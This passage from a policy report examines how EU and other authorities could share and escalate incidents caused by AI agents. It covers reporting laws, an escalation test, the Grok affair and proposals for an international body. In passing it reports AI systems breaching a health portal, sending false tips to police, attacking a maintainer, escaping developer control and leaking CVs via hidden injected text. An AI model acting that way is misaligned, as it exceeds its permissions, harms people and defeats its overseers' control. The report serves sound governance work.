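An informal forum could reduce the duplication. After Italy's order, the European data protection authorities set up a task force on ChatGPT, and in 2025 the EDPB extended it to generative AI in general. Its members exchange information about investigations of companies that have no establishment in Europe and therefore no lead authority. Market surveillance authorities could likewise share information about agents and agree early on who tests what. Each would keep the right to act alone, so none could hold up the others as a lead authority can.

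The AI Office is a single decision-maker, so companies can't choose a lenient country and no other authority has to approve a draft. Removing the approval stages, which took up the last 15 months of the Facebook case, would save about a quarter of the time. But the 40 months before the draft were spent by one authority working at its own pace. The AI Office is also one authority with no deadline for finishing a case, so its cases can still wait in a queue.

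OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and the model behind it, so under the AI Act the AI Office would supervise OpenAI as a provider. If a new fault appeared in ChatGPT, Italy's market surveillance authority might wait four months to learn whether the Office would act. In 2023, by contrast, the Garante issued its order within ten days of a fault, and ChatGPT was back in Italy, with changes, within six weeks. Italy could still use the GDPR's urgent procedure if the new fault involved personal data, but not if ChatGPT was dangerous for some other reason.

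A national authority could also lose jurisdiction over a case halfway through. If the US laboratory bought the Canadian firm while Poland was investigating, the AI Office would become responsible for the provider. The laboratory's lawyers could then use the argument that defeated the Italian fine. Lawmakers could prevent this by adding one sentence letting an authority finish a case it has begun, or at least keeping its temporary measures in force until the Office decides.

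If lawmakers let national authorities take temporary measures against a laboratory's agent, Article 66 would be a good model. A measure could last up to three months, and the AI Office would have to confirm or lift it before it expired. Lawmakers could also borrow from the new GDPR rules, which presume urgency when the responsible authority misses its deadline. They would first have to set a deadline for the AI Office. The GDPR's 15 months would be far too long, because the recruitment agent would rank more than 450,000 people in that time.

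## Sharing incidents and acting together beyond the EU

Authorities inside the EU share a database, deadlines and a duty to answer one another. Outside the EU, a company may not know whom to tell about an incident. In 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to inform the Australian government, then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

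### Reporting duties in other countries

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such break-outs, so the binding rules come mostly from states. The table compares the main duties, including whether a case like the Medicare breach would trigger them.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Would the breach trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duty for model providers | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office | Unclear |
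| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Probably not |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same as California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably not |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Nearly the same as California's | 72 hours | State authorities | Probably not |
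| South Korea, AI Basic Act | None for single incidents; developers of the largest models must have a system for handling them | None | Science ministry, which receives the results of that work | No |
| China, rules on cybersecurity incidents | Serious incidents on networks in China | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Cyberspace regulator, or the police and sector authorities | No |

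The EU entry is unclear because the Act's list of harms doesn't mention hacking. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding.

California's narrow definition covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and a few other events, most of which count only if someone was hurt. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, state officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold. Fischer and Presta find that no break-out so far has clearly met it. New York and Illinois have shortened the reporting deadline, though perhaps nobody has yet had to file such a report.

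None of the AI laws outside the EU would require a report on the recruitment agent. The US state laws cover developers of the most advanced models, and the Canadian firm only rents one. In their memo on independent reporting, written in response to New York's rules, Matias and Zhang note that many of the agent tools people download support finance and business operations. Most of any harm those tools do will fall outside a law that covers only the most advanced models.

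The laws also differ in what an authority may share and with whom. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement. California's law lets officials send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign authorities. If California did receive a report about a breach in Australia, the most obvious official way to pass it to the Australian government would be through the US federal government.

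The United States began building its own incident-reporting system in October 2026. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defense official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. As Hoefer explains, the agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They also define near misses and provide channels for developers to share them with the agencies. The definition of a control incident is broader than the AI Act's definition in that no harm has to follow. But it excludes cases in which an attacker's instructions are the main cause, so a recruitment agent that leaked CVs because of hidden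 text would not qualify.

A short reporting deadline does little to help if the company discovers the incident late. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but Anthropic didn't detect it until late September, and the police heard in early October. Most of that delay would have remained even if Anthropic had been required to report within an hour of discovery.

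### Testing when an incident needs an international response

If every authority forwarded every report, the serious ones would be hard to find. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a procedure for choosing which incidents to forward and tried it on ten cases. An official works through eight criteria in order:

1. AI causation: did AI help to cause the incident, and how confident is that judgment?
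2. Scope: does an existing exemption, such as one for military uses, rule the case out?
3. Immediate escalation: did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, the official escalates without waiting for harm.
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the official assesses them together.
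5. Harm: what kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Spread: does containing the incident require countries to coordinate?
7. Irreversibility: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems or countries may share?

The official then escalates the case for international coordination, alerts other countries, or discards it because it needs no international response.

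| Test incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Grok users create sexualized images of real people | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents exposes about 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Chatbot users show signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert |
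| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Military AI selects targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later attacks a school | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

Gomez and colleagues don't count the three discarded cases as misses. In the ricin case, nobody had confirmed that AI played a part; the targeting case fell under a military exemption; and in the school case, AI might have prevented the attack but didn't cause it. Two cases that the procedure did escalate, the Grok images and the psychological harm, are harder. Neither reached level 4 in any single category when the researchers applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Each scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has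 no rule for combining these scores. The team escalated both cases by treating many incidents as one, but a stricter official could have stopped at level 3.

The test is also small, and the people who designed the criteria applied them themselves, so it is better evidence of where the criteria are hard to use than of how often they give the right answer. The criteria still differ sharply from California's rules. The test predates the break-ins of summer 2026, but a model that escapes its developer's control meets the third criterion even if it hurts nobody.

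The recruitment agent would probably result in an alert. The same instruction causes rejections at many employers, so an official would assess the rejections together, and stopping them would involve at least Canada, Spain and Poland. But age discrimination in hiring is unlikely to count as severe, because the scale's top levels are meant for disasters.

Gomez and colleagues identify four features of the AI Act and SB 53 that lead authorities to miss incidents. Most reporting triggers require confirmed harm, but a developer that knows its model was stolen may never learn what the thief did with it. Under the World Health Organization's rules, by contrast, countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

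The laws also treat each incident separately. Grok users produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak, but an official looking at one image would see a much smaller problem. The EU's law on digital resilience in finance (DORA) already requires banks to assess incidents with the same root cause together.

Some reporting thresholds are hard to apply. Under the AI Act, an engineer may have to decide whether an agent has infringed someone's fundamental rights. California's numerical thresholds are clear but so high that a breach affecting 10,000 people may not count. DORA's thresholds fall between the two and include 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or effects in two member states.

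The last weakness concerns harms that have no beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such ongoing harm would keep a cross-border trigger on permanently, and officials would soon ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying how banks monitor fraud. A bank accepts some fraud, sets a limit on losses, and raises the alarm when they exceed it.

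This would suit a recruitment agent that becomes biased after an update, because complaints would rise above their usual level. It would work less well if the agent had discriminated at the same rate since its first day, because the usual level would already reflect the bias. Authorities would then need to compare the agent with others, or also set an absolute limit.

Better triggers won't help if nobody has the data. Developers see most of the early warning signs but have the least incentive to report them, so Gomez and colleagues argue for making reports compulsory. Even the pooled records of every developer would not have revealed the Russian campaigns, which intelligence services, journalists and independent auditors uncovered.

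### A common form and a network to carry it

Two countries can compare reports of incidents only if the reports describe incidents in the same way. OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers 29 criteria for describing them and lets each country decide how to respond under its own law. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the framework dates from early 2025 and supports both compulsory and voluntary reports. The AI Incident Database says the framework prompted work on incident standards at two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO.

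The framework is essentially a form. If Poland and South Korea both used it, software could match their reports about the same agent, as long as each report identified the agent. But the framework doesn't require anyone to fill in the form or send it abroad.

In May 2026, The Future Society, a think tank, proposed a way to share the reports. Its plan has six pillars, according to *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*, a short notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where one of the co-authors is an affiliate. Governments, international organizations and frontier AI companies would use an internationally distributed infrastructure to jointly detect, prepare for and respond to incidents. More generally, the think tank advocates common reporting frameworks, secure ways to share information, early warning systems and coordinated responses.

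In October it added that governments need the ability to detect and handle incidents at home as well as channels for warning others. Domestic capacity comes first, because a country without a working market surveillance authority has little to contribute to an international network and may be unable to act on the information it receives. Several EU members still had no working authority in the summer of 2026.

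A distributed network would also be easier to start than a new agency, because each country could connect the office it already has. But nobody would be clearly responsible for noticing when 25 small reports describe one large problem. The Commission can do that job in the EU, but a wider network would have to assign it to someone.

### Grok and the regulators

Many authorities acted against the chatbot Grok without a common plan. In December 2025 Grok, which its developer xAI had built into the social network X, began producing thousands of sexualized images of real people, including minors, every hour. Users uploaded a photograph and told Grok to undress the person in it. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* lists the authorities' responses, most of which came in January 2026.

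| Who acted | What they did | Legal basis or threat |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Banned Grok | National powers over online services |
| United Kingdom | The communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation | Online Safety Act |
| France | Widened an existing inquiry and, in February, searched X's Paris offices | Criminal law |
| India | Demanded reports on compliance | National rules for online services |
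| Brazil | The chief prosecutor told X to stop within five days | Threat of legal action |
| European Commission | Ordered X to preserve internal documents | Digital Services Act |
| California | The attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter | State law |

xAI responded by blocking such images only in places where they are illegal, so users elsewhere could go on making them. The EU later changed its law as well. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI that generates non-consensual intimate images, as 57 members of the European Parliament had urged during the affair.

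Just Security calls this a failure of infrastructure, not of political will. It proposes a rapid response network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, that would have to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses a border. Governments would also sign agreements requiring each of them to take some minimum action after a warning.

Exchanging data would have made little difference in the Grok case, because the images were public and regulators in many countries knew about them within days. At the peak rate, users could also have made more than 320,000 images in 48 hours. The regulators lacked an agreed remedy, so the minimum action is the more valuable half of the proposal. It is also harder to negotiate, because it limits what a government can decide for itself.

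Grok acted as a chatbot rather than an agent in this affair, because a person asked for each picture. Anyone could see the result. Exchanging data is much more useful with agents, because the applicant in Kraków can't see what happened in Lyon, and neither can the officials who receive her complaint.

Blocking by country works less well for agents. xAI could protect people in a country fairly well by blocking users there, although someone abroad could still upload their photographs. But neither blocking customers in Poland nor banning sales there would stop the staffing company in Spain from rejecting applicants in Kraków. A useful agreement would therefore have to cover the people an agent affects, wherever its user is.

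The Commission's order to preserve documents is a good model for cases involving AI agents. The Commission could issue it before anyone had decided whether xAI had broken the law, and an agent's logs need the same early protection.

### What makes states report in other fields

Computer emergency response teams, which help organizations deal with cyberattacks, exchange warnings across borders largely because they benefit from it. An attack on one country's hospitals may reach another's the next week, and a team that never shares warnings is likely to receive fewer from the others. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of large AI developers, distinguishes this kind of continuous, two-way information sharing from incident reporting, where a company formally notifies an authority after a defined event.

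The Forum runs its own channel for sharing information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, and takes no part in compulsory reporting. Slides from a US government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), warn against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a reporting duty. That is sensible, since companies will stop talking to one another if each conversation creates legal work. It also suits the companies. The Polish authority would learn nothing about a small firm's recruitment agent from a voluntary exchange among developers.

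States have a stronger reason to report aviation accidents, because reporting leads to a place in the investigation. Under Annex 13 of the international aviation convention, the country where an accident happens notifies the countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based. Each can send a representative. The investigation aims to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, and Gomez and colleagues note that the same principle covers near misses.

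This would translate well to agents. Poland, where the harm occurred, would notify the countries of the provider (Canada), the model (the US) and the deployer (Spain). Canada would have a reason to help, because other countries would otherwise investigate a Canadian product without it. Unlike a plane crash, however, an incident involving an agent can be overlooked, and agents have no equivalent of the registration painted on every airliner.

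States report disease outbreaks because they have a duty to, but also because they may be unable to keep them secret. The WHO can take information from other sources and ask the government to verify it, so a country that stays silent risks being found out. Countries also have a strong reason not to report, since others may respond with travel and trade restrictions. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) treats the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. For AI agents, researchers who search the web for traces are already an outside source, and a country that expects them to find a problem has less to gain from hiding it.

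Of the three, disease notification is the best model for deciding what to report, and aviation is the best model for what happens after a report. The emergency teams show that people can exchange warnings before any treaty exists, but their members already know and trust each other. Most market surveillance authorities don't have that relationship with their counterparts outside the EU.

### Proposals for an international body

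In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the world urgently needs a body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Governments took up the idea after the summer's break-ins. On 21 September the leaders of Norway, Finland and other countries published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for shared reporting of serious incidents and asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Thirty countries and the EU had endorsed it by early November, according to The Future Society.

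At a virtual leaders' meeting on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that countries and companies start a smaller, voluntary pilot for reporting failures and near misses (AsiaOne, 2026). It would begin with shared categories and secure channels. Expert talks are to follow, but according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), there is no timetable.

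Twelve days later, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which commits them to information sharing, reporting and early warning. Its only promise on a permanent mechanism is to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The signatories include Canada, France, Japan, the UK, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or xAI.

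Neither the US nor China signed either text. In September 2025, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council that the US rejected centralized international control of AI. The US has since preferred to deal with its companies directly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, as Fischer and Presta report.

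The US has some reason to resist an international inspectorate, which would mainly inspect American companies because most of the leading laboratories are American. But other governments have a reason to want one. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says allied reactions were mixed after the US cut off access to two Anthropic models in June, because the US had shown that it could cut off access immediately.

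An agency without the US and China could still collect reports about agents used in its member countries, but it could not inspect the laboratories where most of the evidence is. This matters less for market surveillance than for arms control, because an official trying to stop a harmful recruitment agent mainly needs to know that another country has found the fault. Singapore's pilot would be enough for that if it accepted reports about ordinary commercial agents as well as frontier models.

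Cooperation on cross-border AI incidents doesn't need a treaty. Chatham House points out that existing organizations can adopt their own protocols, and suggests that the UN's office for digital technology could write one for these incidents.

### Secrecy, liability and competition

Governments and companies have good reasons not to share everything. Details of how an agent escaped could help an attacker repeat it, and details of how officials noticed could reveal what an intelligence service can see. Sharing in stages avoids much of this risk. A first warning needs only the product, the version, the type of harm and a contact. The recipient can ask for more if it has the same agent on its market, and the sender can refuse. This works less well when the warning has to describe the weakness itself, such as a new way around a model's safeguards. The warning then has to go to the few people who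 can fix the weakness before it goes to 30 governments.

Liability is the harder objection to answer. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed and what the engineers knew would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Sending the report abroad increases the number of courts where it might be used. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. A fair version would protect the report but not the facts behind it. The applicant in Kraków could still use the agent's logs to sue, but not the Canadian firm's admission that its instruction was a mistake. If the protection also covered the logs, a company could keep them out of court by including them in a report.

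Companies also fear that reporting will help their competitors. A firm that reports ten near misses may look more dangerous than one that reports none, and its report may reveal clues to how its product works. A voluntary system makes this worse because the least careful companies can opt out. If every provider has to report and authorities publish only combined figures, a firm risks less by reporting honestly. Other firms still need to learn from these incidents, and GovAI wants developers to share the lessons across the industry. Authorities could describe a fault without naming the company. For example, they could report that an agent rejected older people because it had been instructed to prefer applicants likely to stay ten years. Competitors could then quickly check their own instructions for the same problem.
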